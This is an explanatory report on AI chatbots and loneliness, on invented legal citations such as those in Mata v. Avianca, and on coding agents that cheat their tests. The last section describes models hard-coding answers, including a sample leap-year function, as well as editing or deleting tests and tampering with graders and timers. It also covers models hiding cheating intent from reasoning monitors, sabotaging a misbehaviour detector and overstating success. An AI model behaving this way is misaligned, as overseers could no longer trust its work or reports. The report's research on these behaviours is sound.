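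*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) tested what happens when people give up AI. The 306 people who stopped for 14 days became less lonely and more sociable than the 319 who stopped for one day. Since participants knew what they had given up, some may have made a special effort to see people. They also stopped using AI for all purposes, including work, so it isn't clear how much personal conversations with AI had contributed to their loneliness.

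Folk and Dunn followed more than 2,000 adults for a year and questioned them every three months. According to Hedrih (2026), loneliness seemed to lead people to chatbots, and using chatbots for companionship then seemed to make them lonelier. If so, both explanations of the OpenAI and MIT results could be partly right.

These findings are compatible because a conversation with a chatbot can comfort someone and still replace a later visit to a friend. A 15-minute test would measure only the comfort. The effect may also depend on what the person would otherwise have done. A housebound person, for example, may have nobody to visit. Osmonbekov describes a pilot programme in New York in which nearly 1,000 older adults talked to an AI chatbot and reported less loneliness. A pilot like this would need a comparison group to show that the chatbot was responsible.

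### Could a longer trial have found it before release?

A short test can show whether a chatbot encourages a user to see friends, but not whether the user does so. Risk may also be hard to recognise in any one message, and OpenAI has acknowledged that its signs can be "spread across messages, or buried within otherwise ordinary conversations". OpenAI wrote in August 2025 that its safeguards can also become less reliable as a conversation grows longer. The long simulated conversations it now uses help to check the model, but they cannot show whether a real user loses touch with friends.

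A developer can study real people before a public launch. The OpenAI and MIT trial did not require ChatGPT to be on the market, since the researchers recruited volunteers and gave them special accounts. Payments to the 981 people who finished, at $100 each, came to about $98,000, which is very little for a company of OpenAI's size. OpenAI could have run a similar trial, with a control group and more time for heavy use to develop, before it gave GPT-4o a realistic voice.

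Time is a bigger difficulty than money. OpenAI released versions of GPT-4o in late March and late April 2025, so a four-week trial of the first would have ended about when the second came out. But dependence probably changes less between monthly updates than the tone of answers does. A developer could run the full trial on each major model or new feature, such as voice or memory, and shorter tests on smaller updates.

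Such a trial could measure common effects like changes in loneliness, but would probably miss rare and severe ones. If 0.15 percent of users show signs of heightened attachment in a given week, a group of 981 would include one or two. The developer would need about 67,000 people to expect 100 such users. The developer could instead recruit people who are already lonely, but this requires careful monitoring and a plan for helping anyone who gets worse. Paying people to use a chatbot every day also makes it harder to tell who would have kept using it without payment.

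In a better trial, volunteers would use the chatbot as much as they liked and then lose access to it for two weeks. This would directly test whether they could stop, which none of the OpenAI and MIT questionnaires could do. Something similar happened to users of Replika and GPT-4o, without their consent, when the companies changed or withdrew those chatbots.

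## What did court cases add to what was known about invented citations?

Invented citations are among the easiest AI errors to detect, because anyone with a legal database can check in a minute whether a court case exists, whereas finding out whether a chatbot has made someone lonelier takes months. Developers had already warned about false answers in general when a New York law firm filed a brief full of fake cases in March 2023. Researchers had been measuring hallucination for years, and OpenAI had told ChatGPT's users that its answers could be wrong.

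### What researchers knew before ChatGPT

Much of the early work dealt with summaries. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) had people check summaries written by several neural networks. Every model's summaries contained substantial material that the original documents did not support. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022), published nine months before ChatGPT, describes an analysis in which 25 percent of summaries from the best systems contained hallucinations. It adds that a summary with much invented material could still score well on ROUGE, a standard measure that counts the words a summary shares with one written by a person. A developer could therefore raise the score without reducing the errors.

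Adding a false detail to a summary is a milder fault than making up a court case, but warnings about more serious consequences soon followed. In a 2021 DeepMind report, Weidinger and colleagues discussed misplaced trust in chatbots and listed material harm from false information in fields such as medicine and law. When OpenAI announced ChatGPT in November 2022, it acknowledged that the model sometimes wrote plausible but incorrect answers. The GPT-4 System Card, published two weeks after the New York brief, warned that hallucinations could become more dangerous as models became more truthful, because users would learn to trust them.

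### Why a model invents a case

An American citation such as "925 F.3d 1339 (11th Cir. 2019)" gives a volume number, a series of law reports, a page, a court and a year. Language models are trained on so many citations that they learn this form very well. But which case begins on page 1339 of volume 925 is arbitrary, so a model cannot infer it from a rule, and unless the case is famous, the training data may mention it only a few times. A model that predicts likely text can then produce a citation with the right form and the wrong content, much as someone who knows the format of local telephone numbers could write down a convincing one without knowing whose it is.

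Later training could teach a model to admit that it doesn't know. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) argues that the usual tests discourage this. On many of them, a correct answer earns a point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing, so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it.

Suppose two models take a test of 1,000 questions and each can answer 700 correctly without guessing. One leaves the other 300 blank and scores 70 percent. The other guesses, gets 30 of the 300 right and scores 73 percent, so it ranks higher despite giving 270 false answers. If the test deducted a point for each wrong answer, the guessing model would score 46 percent. In this example, any deduction above one ninth of a point would put the model that left blanks ahead.

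This explains why hallucination can persist even though developers know about it. Kalai and colleagues also argue that ordinary training would produce errors even if the training data contained none. When they asked three popular models for the title of Kalai's dissertation, all three gave a wrong title and year.

### Mata v. Avianca

In February 2022, Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, claiming that a serving cart had hit his knee on a flight to New York. Avianca asked a federal court to dismiss the case, arguing that he had sued too late under the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, wanted to argue that the airline's bankruptcy had paused the time limit. Schwartz normally worked in state courts, and his firm's research service gave him limited access to federal cases. He had heard about ChatGPT and assumed it was "like a super search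 engine".

According to Judge P. Kevin Castel's *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (2023), Schwartz first told ChatGPT to argue that bankruptcy suspends the time limit, and it did so without citing any cases. When he then asked for supporting case law, specific holdings and more cases, ChatGPT made them up. His requests assumed that favourable cases existed, which probably made an invented case more likely than an answer that there were none.

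A colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed the brief because Schwartz was not admitted to practise in that court. LoDuca checked the style but read none of the cases. They filed the brief on 1 March 2023. Two weeks later, Avianca's lawyers replied that they could not find most of the cases. The court searched and could not find them either. In April, Castel ordered LoDuca to produce copies.

The lawyers submitted excerpts that ChatGPT had written. One was from a supposed Eleventh Circuit decision, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, cited as 925 F.3d 1339. That citation belongs to an unrelated decision of another court. Two of the three judges named in the excerpt do sit on the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, but the third sits elsewhere. The text begins with a claim over one man's death and turns into a complaint by another man who had missed a flight. Castel calls its legal analysis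 "gibberish". The excerpt also cites other cases that don't exist, and another of the fake opinions cites itself as a precedent.

Schwartz asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real, and it replied that he could find the case in the two main commercial databases. He admitted on 25 May that the cases had come from ChatGPT. On 22 June, Castel imposed a single $5,000 penalty on the two lawyers and their firm. He also ordered them to write to their client and to every judge the fake opinions named as an author.

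Judge Castel saw nothing inherently improper in using a reliable AI tool, and he penalized the lawyers more for their own conduct than for ChatGPT's errors. Schwartz had searched for *Varghese* and failed to find it, but he submitted the excerpts without telling the court. To get more time, LoDuca falsely claimed to be on holiday. Castel wrote that the record "would look quite different" if they had owned up soon after Avianca's reply.

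The opposing side found the error because it had a reason to look up every case. Few other uses of a chatbot have this check, because a user who asks for a medical reference or a historical quotation usually has no opponent who would benefit from finding a mistake.

### Why a list of cases is not a rate

Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, began collecting court cases involving invented citations in April 2025 because he could find little data on them. Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, put his total at 2,334 on 23 November 2026. He finds them through referrals, targeted searches and software that extracts and labels the details.

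Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* mainly includes decisions in which a court or tribunal found or implied that a party relied on hallucinated material. It also includes some in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. In May 2023, before *Mata*, an Australian appeals court dismissed an appeal by a man who represented himself and cited authorities that did not exist. The court suggested that a program such as ChatGPT might have helped him.

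The most detailed recent breakdown comes from Vaquill, a company that sells legal data and has an interest in the subject. It counted the entries in Charlotin's public file on 12 October 2026, when there were 2,184. Of these, 1,492 were American, and 885 of the American cases involved people representing themselves. Another 587 involved lawyers:

| Year | US entries involving a lawyer |
|---|---|
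| 2023 | 4 |
| 2024 | 14 |
| 2025 | 207 |
| 2026, to 12 October | 361 |

Some entries record a warning rather than a sanction, and not every error is an invented case. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) relays an analysis by another company, LawDistrict, which classed 53 percent of 3,609 errors as fabricated citations, 26 percent as misrepresentations of real cases and 20 percent as false quotations.

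We can't tell from these figures how often AI-assisted filings contain errors. A case enters the database only if somebody notices the error, a court writes about it, and Charlotin finds the decision. Suppose lawyers file 2,000 briefs with fake citations in one year, and courts discuss 10 percent of them in decisions. The next year, lawyers file 1,000 such briefs, but courts have become more alert and discuss 30 percent. The count would rise from 200 to 300 even though the number of briefs with fake citations fell by half.

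The same difficulty applies to a fall in the count. In February 2026, the Fifth Circuit (2026), a federal appeals court, cited the database and wrote that the problem "shows no sign of abating". But Robert reports that the number of cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better models and tools. That is plausible, but he may still find more decisions from recent months, and courts may be less inclined to write about a familiar mistake. He also thinks there aren't that many cases, all things considered, which is hard to check without knowing how many filings involve AI.

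Researchers have come closer to measuring the true rate of invented citations in scientific papers. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) describes a check of 111 million references in 2.5 million papers, whether or not anyone had complained about them. It conservatively estimates that there were 146,932 hallucinated references in 2025. Preprint moderators and journals had caught only a fraction of these, which suggests that detected cases can be a small part of the total.

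Someone could do the same for court filings. *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes a free tool that compares the citations in a document with more than 18 million known ones and flags those it can't find. Running it on a random sample of filings and checking the flagged citations by hand would give the rate of invented citations, which the database can't provide.

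### How often models make legal errors

*Large Legal Fictions* (Dahl, Magesh and colleagues, 2024) was an early study of legal hallucination in general-purpose models. According to *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), the models hallucinated at least 58 percent of the time. That figure includes wrong statements about real cases as well as invented cases, and the models are now obsolete.

Companies that sold research tools to lawyers claimed to have solved the problem with retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a database and gives the model the documents it finds. LexisNexis had promised "hallucination-free" legal citations. Magesh and Surani (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested its product and two from Thomson Reuters under a plan they had registered in advance. The tools did better than GPT-4 but still hallucinated between 17 and 33 percent of the time. The products have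 changed since, so the rates don't describe the current versions, but the test showed that lawyers could not rely on the sellers' assurances.

Newer studies differ on how much models have improved. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) counted a citation as hallucinated if the case did not exist or its name did not match the reference in Westlaw, a commercial legal database. The rate fell from around 25 percent in GPT-3.5 to 1.23 percent in early versions of GPT-4o from mid-2024, then rose in later models. GPT-5.1 did worse than the best of those 2024 versions, according to *Commit or Abstain?*.

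Newer models also put more citations into each document, so the number of fakes can rise even when the rate falls. A brief with five citations and a 4 percent error rate contains 0.2 fake citations on average, while one with 20 citations and a 2 percent rate contains 0.4. GPT-3.5 mostly cited landmark cases, whereas GPT-4o drew on a much wider range, including cases a judge would be less likely to recognise.

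*NitiBench+* (2026), a test of 33 models on Thai law, had more favourable results. The best models almost never invented a citation, even from memory, but some weaker ones often did. One open model, GLM 5.3 Flash, invented 14.9 percent of its citations, and a version with extra legal training invented 11.1 percent. When the models could search, all 13 proprietary ones had rates at or near zero, and the high rates came from models that rarely or never used the search tool. However, the test checked citations of statutes, which are probably easier for a model to memorise than court decisions because a country has far fewer of them.

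Some of the disagreement between studies may come from how they measure invented citations. *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (2026) checked the same text against two versions of a national legal registry, built ten weeks apart. The four systems' hallucination rates were 15 to 21 percent with one version and 0.1 to 1.1 percent with the other, and their ranking changed too. A genuine law can look invented if it is missing from the registry, so small differences between studies mean little unless somebody has also checked the registries they used.

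Models may now be good enough at research that fake cases are no longer the main concern. In October 2025, the testing company Vals AI published *VLAIR* (2025), which compared how ChatGPT, three legal AI products and a group of lawyers answered 200 legal research questions. The four AI products scored within four points of one another (LawNext, 2025) and did at least as well as the lawyers. However, the leading legal research companies did not take part, according to *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out*.

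Hicks describes a newer test of AI-written briefs in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points unnecessarily, dropped strong arguments or relied on decisions that courts had set aside. A citation checker won't catch a needless concession, and the opponent who benefits from it has no reason to point it out.

### Why lawyers kept filing fake cases

The court cases showed how people responded to convincing false answers. OpenAI had said that ChatGPT could be wrong, but Schwartz had used it as a search engine and thought that a case it supplied must exist somewhere. In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Pfefferkorn looked at 114 American cases from June 2023 to October 2025 that involved lawyers. In many, the lawyer hadn't understood that AI tools could produce false results.

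Solo practices and firms of up to 25 lawyers made up 90 percent of the firms in that sample. They may be more likely to submit invented citations because they have less money for research databases and fewer colleagues to check a draft. But small practices dominate the American legal profession, so the figure doesn't prove that a lawyer in a small firm is much more likely to make the mistake. Among the 34 cases that named a tool, 18 involved ChatGPT, and several involved products made for lawyers rather than ordinary chatbots.

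Willison (2025) recalled hoping that the publicity around *Mata* would "inoculate" lawyers against similar mistakes. Two years later he called that hope naive, and most of the known cases were still to come. By then, lack of knowledge in the profession was a poor explanation for the mistakes, because courts had issued orders about AI and the American Bar Association had published formal advice in July 2024. Pfefferkorn suggests that some lawyers never read the warnings, and that others will certify that AI is unreliable but still file its errors because they are overworked or trust a colleague's draft.

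Judges can also issue orders with invented citations. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) describes a federal judge in Mississippi whose order cited a nonexistent appeals court decision and quoted people who did not exist. A law clerk had used an AI tool. In October 2026, the Fifth Circuit overturned a later injunction in the case and sent the case to another judge.

### What courts changed

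Courts mostly responded by enforcing an existing duty. Under the rule Castel applied, anyone who files a legal argument in federal court must first make a reasonable inquiry into whether the law supports it. Some courts have gone further. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) quotes a change to one state's court rules that requires filers to verify that their authorities "exist and are accurately cited". Texas has proposed a similar rule, but the Fifth Circuit considered a special rule on AI and decided against it.

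Penalties have become heavier in some cases. Vaquill found a median penalty of $3,000 in American cases involving lawyers where a sum was recorded, but a federal court in Oregon imposed a total of $110,204.38 in one. In June 2026, another appeals court suspended lawyers from practising before it for six months. The judges indicated that they might have imposed a lighter penalty if the lawyers had admitted using AI when they tried to correct their filing. Like Castel, they treated concealment as worse than the original error.

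These penalties gave lawyers a strong reason to check their citations but put little direct pressure on the companies that made the models. Castel sanctioned Mata's lawyers and their firm, not OpenAI. OpenAI did not promise to treat hallucinations as a reason to block a launch until May 2025, nearly two years after *Mata*, and it did so in response to complaints about GPT-4o's flattery.

### Could a study of lawyers have shown this earlier?

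OpenAI could have learned from its own testing that ChatGPT invented cases. If a quarter of a model's citations are fake, as *Who Checks the Citations?* estimated for GPT-3.5, a tester who spends an afternoon looking up 20 of them has a 99.7 percent chance of finding at least one fake, assuming the errors are independent.

Testing whether lawyers would file invented citations requires human participants, because the filing happens outside the conversation with the model. A developer could have given 50 lawyers a realistic assignment in an unfamiliar area of law, with a deadline and limited database access, and counted how many submitted a citation without looking it up. If one lawyer in ten did so, the study would have a 99.5 percent chance of catching at least one, but it would probably miss a lapse that only one in 1,000 made.

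People who know that researchers are watching tend to be more careful, and a paid exercise can't reproduce the pressure of a real caseload. A study would also have needed a separate group of people without legal training, since they account for most of the American entries in Charlotin's database. Even a perfect study would not have shown how courts would divide the blame among a lawyer, a colleague who signed without reading, and the software.

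ChatGPT's general warning did not stop Schwartz from trusting the chatbot. A developer could have compared ways of preventing this mistake. For example, it could have required the model to link every case to a copy of the decision, then tested whether lawyers did better and whether they noticed when a link was missing.

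## Who first caught coding agents cheating on their tests?

Programmers can check a coding agent's work automatically with tests, which are short programs that run the code on examples and compare its output with the right answers. Developers also use test results as a reward when they train coding agents. Both uses assume that code works if it passes the tests. In February 2025, Anthropic disclosed that its new model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, sometimes made the tests pass without solving the problem. The company had found this in its training records. People who tried the model before launch had not noticed it.

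### How a program can pass its tests without working

Suppose a programmer asks an agent for a function that recognises leap years and supplies four tests: 1900 (no), 2000 (yes), 2023 (no) and 2024 (yes). The correct rule is that years divisible by 4 are leap years, except for those divisible by 100 but not by 400. The agent gets the exception wrong several times, the tests keep failing, and it finally writes this:

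```python
def is_leap(year):
    answers = {1900: False, 2000: True, 2023: False, 2024: True}
    return answers.get(year, False)
```

The function looks up the four expected answers and returns "False" for every other year, so it passes all the tests but gets 2028 wrong. Programmers call this hard-coding. In a subtler version, called special-casing, the agent keeps the crude rule "divisible by 4" and adds a line for 1900. That function is right for most years but wrong for 2100. The agent could also edit or delete the test for 1900.

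Training can reward all of these. If the training system gives one point when every test passes and none otherwise, the list of answers gets the same point as the correct rule. This matters more on hard tasks. Suppose that in 100 attempts at an easy task, a model solves it properly 60 times and hard-codes the answers twice. About 97 percent of the rewarded attempts are proper solutions. In 100 attempts at a hard task, it might solve it properly once and hard-code the answers four times. Then 80 percent of the rewarded attempts are cheats, and training makes attempts like them more likely in the next round.

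A developer can hold back extra tests, such as 2028 and 2100, that the agent isn't shown. This defeats simple hard-coding, but an agent with free access to a computer may find the hidden tests or tamper with the scoring program.

*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) describes an experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception. They trained OpenAI's reasoning model o3 on statements about what its users and developers wanted and what the grading program would reward. When these conflicted, o3 strongly favoured the grading program, and did so more as training went on. Rogero works for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against the development of superhuman AI and has an interest in alarming examples, but most of his examples come from AI developers and independent testers.

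### The theory and the early examples

Researchers had described the problem almost nine years before Anthropic's disclosure. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), which Dario Amodei wrote with Chris Olah and others before co-founding Anthropic, listed reward hacking as one of five problems. For example, a cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess might switch off its cameras. The researchers expected the danger to grow as agents became more complex, because agents would have more strategies available, including some that raised the score in ways the designer had not intended.

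This was a prediction, but it didn't mention language models, and a developer could not have used it to work out what year coding agents would start to cheat.

There were many demonstrations by 2020, when Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind published a collection of them under the name "specification gaming". In Rogero's summary, a boat in a racing game circles to collect bonuses and never finishes the race. A robot claw meant to grasp a ball hovers in front of it instead, so the person judging thinks it has succeeded.

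Some early cases involved software repair. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), by Joel Lehman, Jeff Clune and colleagues, describes a system that fixed programs through random changes and selection. Given a sorting program to repair, it made the program return an empty list, which the test accepted as sorted. Another time, it deleted the file containing the correct answers, and the test then accepted an empty output as a match. The system did this without any understanding of tests, so this kind of cheating requires only a faulty score and enough attempts.

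### What Anthropic disclosed at launch

Anthropic's system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet has a short section on the problem, headed "Excessive Focus on Passing Tests". In coding tools such as Claude Code, the model occasionally wrote code that just returned the values a test expected, or changed the test to match its faulty output. It usually did this after several failed attempts at a real solution, especially when a problem was very hard or the tests contradicted one another. It often labelled the workaround in a comment, for example as a special case for a particular test, so a programmer who read the code could have spotted it.

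Anthropic attributed the behavior to reward hacking during reinforcement learning. Automated classifiers had detected it in training transcripts, and the company put "partial mitigations" in place before launch. Anthropic said user testing had missed the problem because it was rare in normal use and mostly appeared after repeated attempts at particular kinds of programming task.

The same card also shows how easy reward hacking was to miss. Anthropic had run classifiers over the model's written reasoning in 9,833 conversations, chosen at random from a varied set of prompts, and found none. By the rule of three, that puts the rate below about 1 in 3,300 for such prompts, but it reveals almost nothing about long coding sessions in which the tests keep failing, and training had produced a great many of those.

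Anthropic disclosed the behaviour openly but gave no rate for it before or after the mitigations, and outsiders couldn't examine the training transcripts. *Anthropic releases Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking*, a forum post about the launch, quotes the passage, but with "often" in place of Anthropic's "occasionally".

Users of coding assistants then saw similar behaviour. One developer complained in 2025 that an assistant faced with failing tests had "just casually deleted my test file". Anthropic soon acknowledged that Claude 3.7 Sonnet tended to cheat on tests, in the May 2025 system card for its next models, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Taucher (2025), posting in a forum for users of the mathematical programming language Lean, quoted that passage along with Anthropic's definitions of hard-coding and special-casing, and urged people to read system cards before asking about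 a model's faults.

By then Anthropic was evaluating reward hacking as one of its named risks. In September 2025, the company corrected some figures it had published in May, which came from coding tasks that were impossible to complete without cheating. Its *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025), published the same month, again includes evaluations of reward hacking, which customers can use to compare successive models.

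### An outsider checks Sakana's results

In the same month as Anthropic's disclosure, the Japanese start-up Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer. The system used language models to write kernels, small programs that run calculations on graphics chips. It generated many versions of each kernel, tested them and built on the fastest that gave correct results. Sakana claimed that its kernels often ran 10 to 100 times faster than ordinary code in PyTorch, a standard library for machine learning.

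Sakana already knew that its system could cheat. Halfacree (2025) reports in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* that the company had thrown out some early results because the system had reused answers from a previous PyTorch run. But Sakana missed other cases. A Twitter user called main_horse tested the published kernels and found that the system had exploited a memory flaw in the scoring program, which let some kernels avoid the correctness check. By 24 February, Sakana had apologised and promised to revise its paper.

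*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) describes a weakness of this kind in KernelBench, the set of tasks that Sakana used. KernelBench runs the reference program, which produces the correct result, before it runs the new kernel, so the kernel can return that result without calculating anything. A kernel that does this is also very fast, so a search for the fastest kernel will tend to select it.

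Sakana AI had also been warned about the tasks. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, had found problems in about 40 of KernelBench's 250 tasks and left out trivial or abnormal ones in its own work. In its revised paper, Sakana wrote that it had kept the tasks as they were so that results would be easy to compare with earlier ones. It described the exploit as affecting "a small percentage of cases".

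Loopholes in the tests had a large effect on the headline results. In *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) ran a newer version of Sakana's approach on 200 KernelBench tasks. The kernels were on average 3.13 times as fast as the originals, but the average fell to 1.49 after they excluded the tasks with loopholes. Some cheating kernels had appeared to be 50 to 120 times faster.

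The cheating came to light because Sakana had published more than 17,000 kernels and someone ran them to check the claims, not because a customer's product broke. The case supports publishing code for others to check, which a company can do without deploying anything. It also shows that a developer who catches one cheat may wrongly believe it has caught them all.

### What OpenAI and METR found in the following months

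In March 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI published *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*. They had used a second model to read the private reasoning that a model in training wrote before it acted. In one passage that Rogero reprints, the model wrote that the tests only call the main function and check that it returns successfully. It then wrote "Let's hack" after outlining a plan to skip the real work when the input is empty.

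Baker and colleagues found that penalising such thoughts during training could teach the model to keep cheating while hiding its intention. Developers who train on the monitor's verdict may therefore no longer be able to rely on the monitor to detect cheating.

Anthropic had already found that written reasoning can leave out a cheat. For the Claude 3.7 Sonnet card, it gave the model multiple-choice questions, some of which included grading code that revealed an answer. When the code changed the model's answer, the model mentioned using it in its reasoning 0 percent of the time, to the nearest percent. The two companies' results are compatible, because choosing a letter requires no planning, whereas an agent that needs several steps to get around a test suite probably has to work them out in writing. The monitor may therefore be more useful for catching elaborate cheating than simple shortcuts.

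METR published *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* in June 2025, after testing o3 and other models from outside the companies. Its tasks included making programs run faster. In one case, a model replaced the function that the scoring program used to read the time, which made the measured speed meaningless. METR also tried adding instructions to the task, with the following results, which Rogero reproduces:

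| Added instruction | Attempts with reward hacking |
|---|---|
| None | 80 percent |
| Use only methods that the task's designer probably intended | 95 percent |
| Do not cheat | 80 percent |
| Do not reward hack | 70 percent |
| The code will help Alzheimer's research, so take no shortcuts | 70 percent |

The small differences between the rows may be due to chance, especially if METR made only a few dozen attempts with each wording. But no instruction came close to stopping the behaviour, so the models had not simply misunderstood what METR wanted. *Quickly Assessing Reward Hacking-like Behavior in LLMs*, a smaller check that adapted METR's task and three others, also found that o3 cheated by far the most, and that it often did so when told not to. Claude Opus 4 cheated less than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is consistent with Anthropic having made progress.

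### Tests that only a cheat can pass

Cheats and real solutions can both pass an ordinary test, so someone has to read the code to tell them apart. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoided this by altering tests so that they contradicted the written task. For example, an agent might be asked to write a function that recognises prime numbers, but the test would only pass if the function classified 7 as not prime. Agents were told to follow the description, leave the tests alone, and stop and report any test that seemed wrong. An honest agent would therefore score zero, and every pass counted as cheating.

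The researchers altered tasks from LiveCodeBench, a collection of short, self-contained problems, and SWE-bench, a collection of real bugs from large software projects. They either changed one expected answer or added a test that contradicted an existing one. OpenAI's GPT-5 cheated on 76 percent of the SWE-bench tasks with a changed answer and 54 percent of those with contradictory tests. The second rate may be lower because contradictory tests were more obviously broken, while a single odd value could look like a requirement missing from the task description. On LiveCodeBench problems with a changed answer, GPT-5 cheated only 2.9 percent of the time.

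On the contradictory SWE-bench tasks, Claude models usually cheated by editing the tests, while OpenAI's models used a wider range of tricks, such as creating an object that evaluates as equal to whatever the test compares it with. Another trick was to count how often a test had called the function and return a different answer the second time, which passes two tests with opposite expected results.

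Zhong and colleagues also showed that cheating rates depended heavily on the models' instructions, their options and their access to the tests. On the short problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated 92 percent of the time under loose instructions and 1 percent under the strictest, while o3 still cheated 33 percent of the time under the strictest. On SWE-bench, strict wording reduced GPT-5's rate only from 66 to 54 percent, but letting the model hand the problem to a person reduced it to 9 percent. That option helped much less with Claude Opus 4.1. Hiding the tests almost eliminated cheating for all the models, but they also solved fewer of the ordinary tasks because they couldn't use test results to correct their mistakes.

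Developers therefore can't use these percentages to predict what customers will see. Real projects rarely have deliberately impossible tests, but they do have outdated and contradictory ones, and customers write looser instructions than careful researchers do. The experiments are still useful before release because they are cheap to run and show which conditions provoke cheating. Anthropic was using impossible tasks by May 2025, five months before *ImpossibleBench* appeared, so a developer didn't need outsiders to invent the method.

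*EvilGenie* (2025) extended such testing to the coding tools that companies sell. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code both engaged in explicit reward hacking, and Google's Gemini CLI also misbehaved.

### From cheating to sabotage

Anthropic reported in November 2025 that learning to cheat on tests could change a model's behaviour more broadly. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* describes the experiment. The researchers gave a model hints about how to manipulate its rewards, then trained it in real programming environments. It learned to cheat, as they expected. Without being trained to, it also began to consider harmful goals, cooperate with imagined criminals and pretend to share its developers' aims. When the researchers asked it to help with code for the safety study itself, it wrote a weakened tool for detecting misbehaviour.

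RLHF corrected only part of this. Afterwards, the model behaved well in chat but badly in programming tasks, so a developer who tested it mainly in chat would have thought it safe.

Changing the training instructions worked better. When the instructions allowed reward hacking, the model still cheated but showed far less of the other misbehaviour. When they strictly forbade it, the other misbehaviour increased. The researchers argue that a model that cheats with permission isn't breaking a rule, so training doesn't teach it to see itself as a rule-breaker. Anthropic said it already used this method, called inoculation prompting, in training Claude. Rogero notes that nobody fully understands why it works and that later research has found gaps in it.

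The researchers had supplied the hints about cheating, so the experiment doesn't establish how often ordinary training would have this effect. But it does give developers a reason to care about hacks that no customer would notice. A user who rejects a faulty leap-year function has no way to discover that the same training also made the model more willing to undermine safety research.

### When cheating spoils the measurement

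In 2026, cheating made it increasingly hard to tell how capable a model was. METR reported in May that Claude Opus 4.6 had tried to reward hack in about 80 percent of its attempts at tasks in an early version of the MirrorCode test, often by trying to extract the grading criteria from the testing software. In June, Cursor, which makes a code editor, used a model to audit 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at the SWE-bench Pro benchmark. Rogero reports that, according to the audit, 63 percent of the successful attempts had retrieved a known solution rather than working one out.

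A developer can discover the same problem when its own scores look too good. In *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, Poolside, which builds coding models, describes how its score on one benchmark suddenly jumped while its scores on others did not. The agent had found the official fix in the project's history, which was still in the test files. Poolside easily removed the history, but then found other hacks, some of which it could not prevent by repairing the benchmark.

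METR faced the same difficulty with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR measures a model's ability by its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. On one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its early submissions that revealed the secret tests. On another, it extracted source code describing the expected answer. METR's estimates of the model's time horizon ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored the cheating.

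A made-up example shows how the range can become so wide. Suppose a model attempts many tasks that would take a person 100 hours. It solves 30 percent honestly, cheats on 40 percent and fails the rest. If cheating counts as failure, the success rate is 30 percent and the time horizon is shorter than 100 hours. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 70 percent and the horizon is longer. If the cheating attempts are left out, the rate is 50 percent and the horizon is 100 hours. None of these methods is clearly right, because the model might have been able to solve the tasks it cheated on honestly.

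METR did not consider the GPT-5.6 Sol results a robust measure of what the model could do. According to Rogero, the model had cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same set-up. A developer or government that relies on such measurements to decide which precautions a model needs could take too many or too few.

It isn't clear that more capable models always cheat more. Cursor found that they generally did, except among OpenAI's GPT models. *ImpossibleBench* found the same pattern except among Claude models, and another benchmark, *SpecBench*, found that more capable models cheated less. Models' methods of cheating do seem to be getting more elaborate. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face, apparently to cheat on an evaluation.

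### What users added

AI developers caught coding agents cheating before users did. Theorists had named the problem in 2016, Anthropic found it in Claude 3.7 Sonnet before launch, and OpenAI saw its models planning to cheat during training. Cheating was easier to find in training than in ordinary use because models made enormous numbers of attempts at hard tasks, each with an automatic score they could exploit. Developers cannot observe the harms of sycophancy and emotional dependence in the same way, because a training run does not show a user losing touch with friends.

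People outside the companies contributed more by testing the products than by using them. The Twitter user who checked Sakana's kernels corrected a false claim, and METR showed that telling a model not to cheat did not reliably stop it. Outsiders are useful partly because a company can benefit from an inflated score until someone checks it.

Users' complaints revealed some of the ways coding agents cheat, such as deleting a test file. Because these users were customers, their complaints also put commercial pressure on the companies selling the agents. That may help explain why Anthropic acknowledged the old model's tendency to cheat when it introduced the next one, though reward hacking also threatened its safety research and benchmark results. The complaints did not change the basic explanation of why models cheat.

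Real use can show how often cheating affects people's work, which training records can't. Transluce, an AI research organisation, published an estimate in August 2026, eighteen months after Anthropic's disclosure. According to Rogero, Transluce examined transcripts of real coding sessions for agents that exaggerated their success or weakened the checks on their work. In nearly 2 percent of the transcripts, the behaviour was flagrant or had serious consequences. At that rate, a programmer who starts ten sessions a day would encounter about one such case a week. These two behaviours only partly overlap with reward hacking, and the people whose sessions Transluce examined may not be typical.

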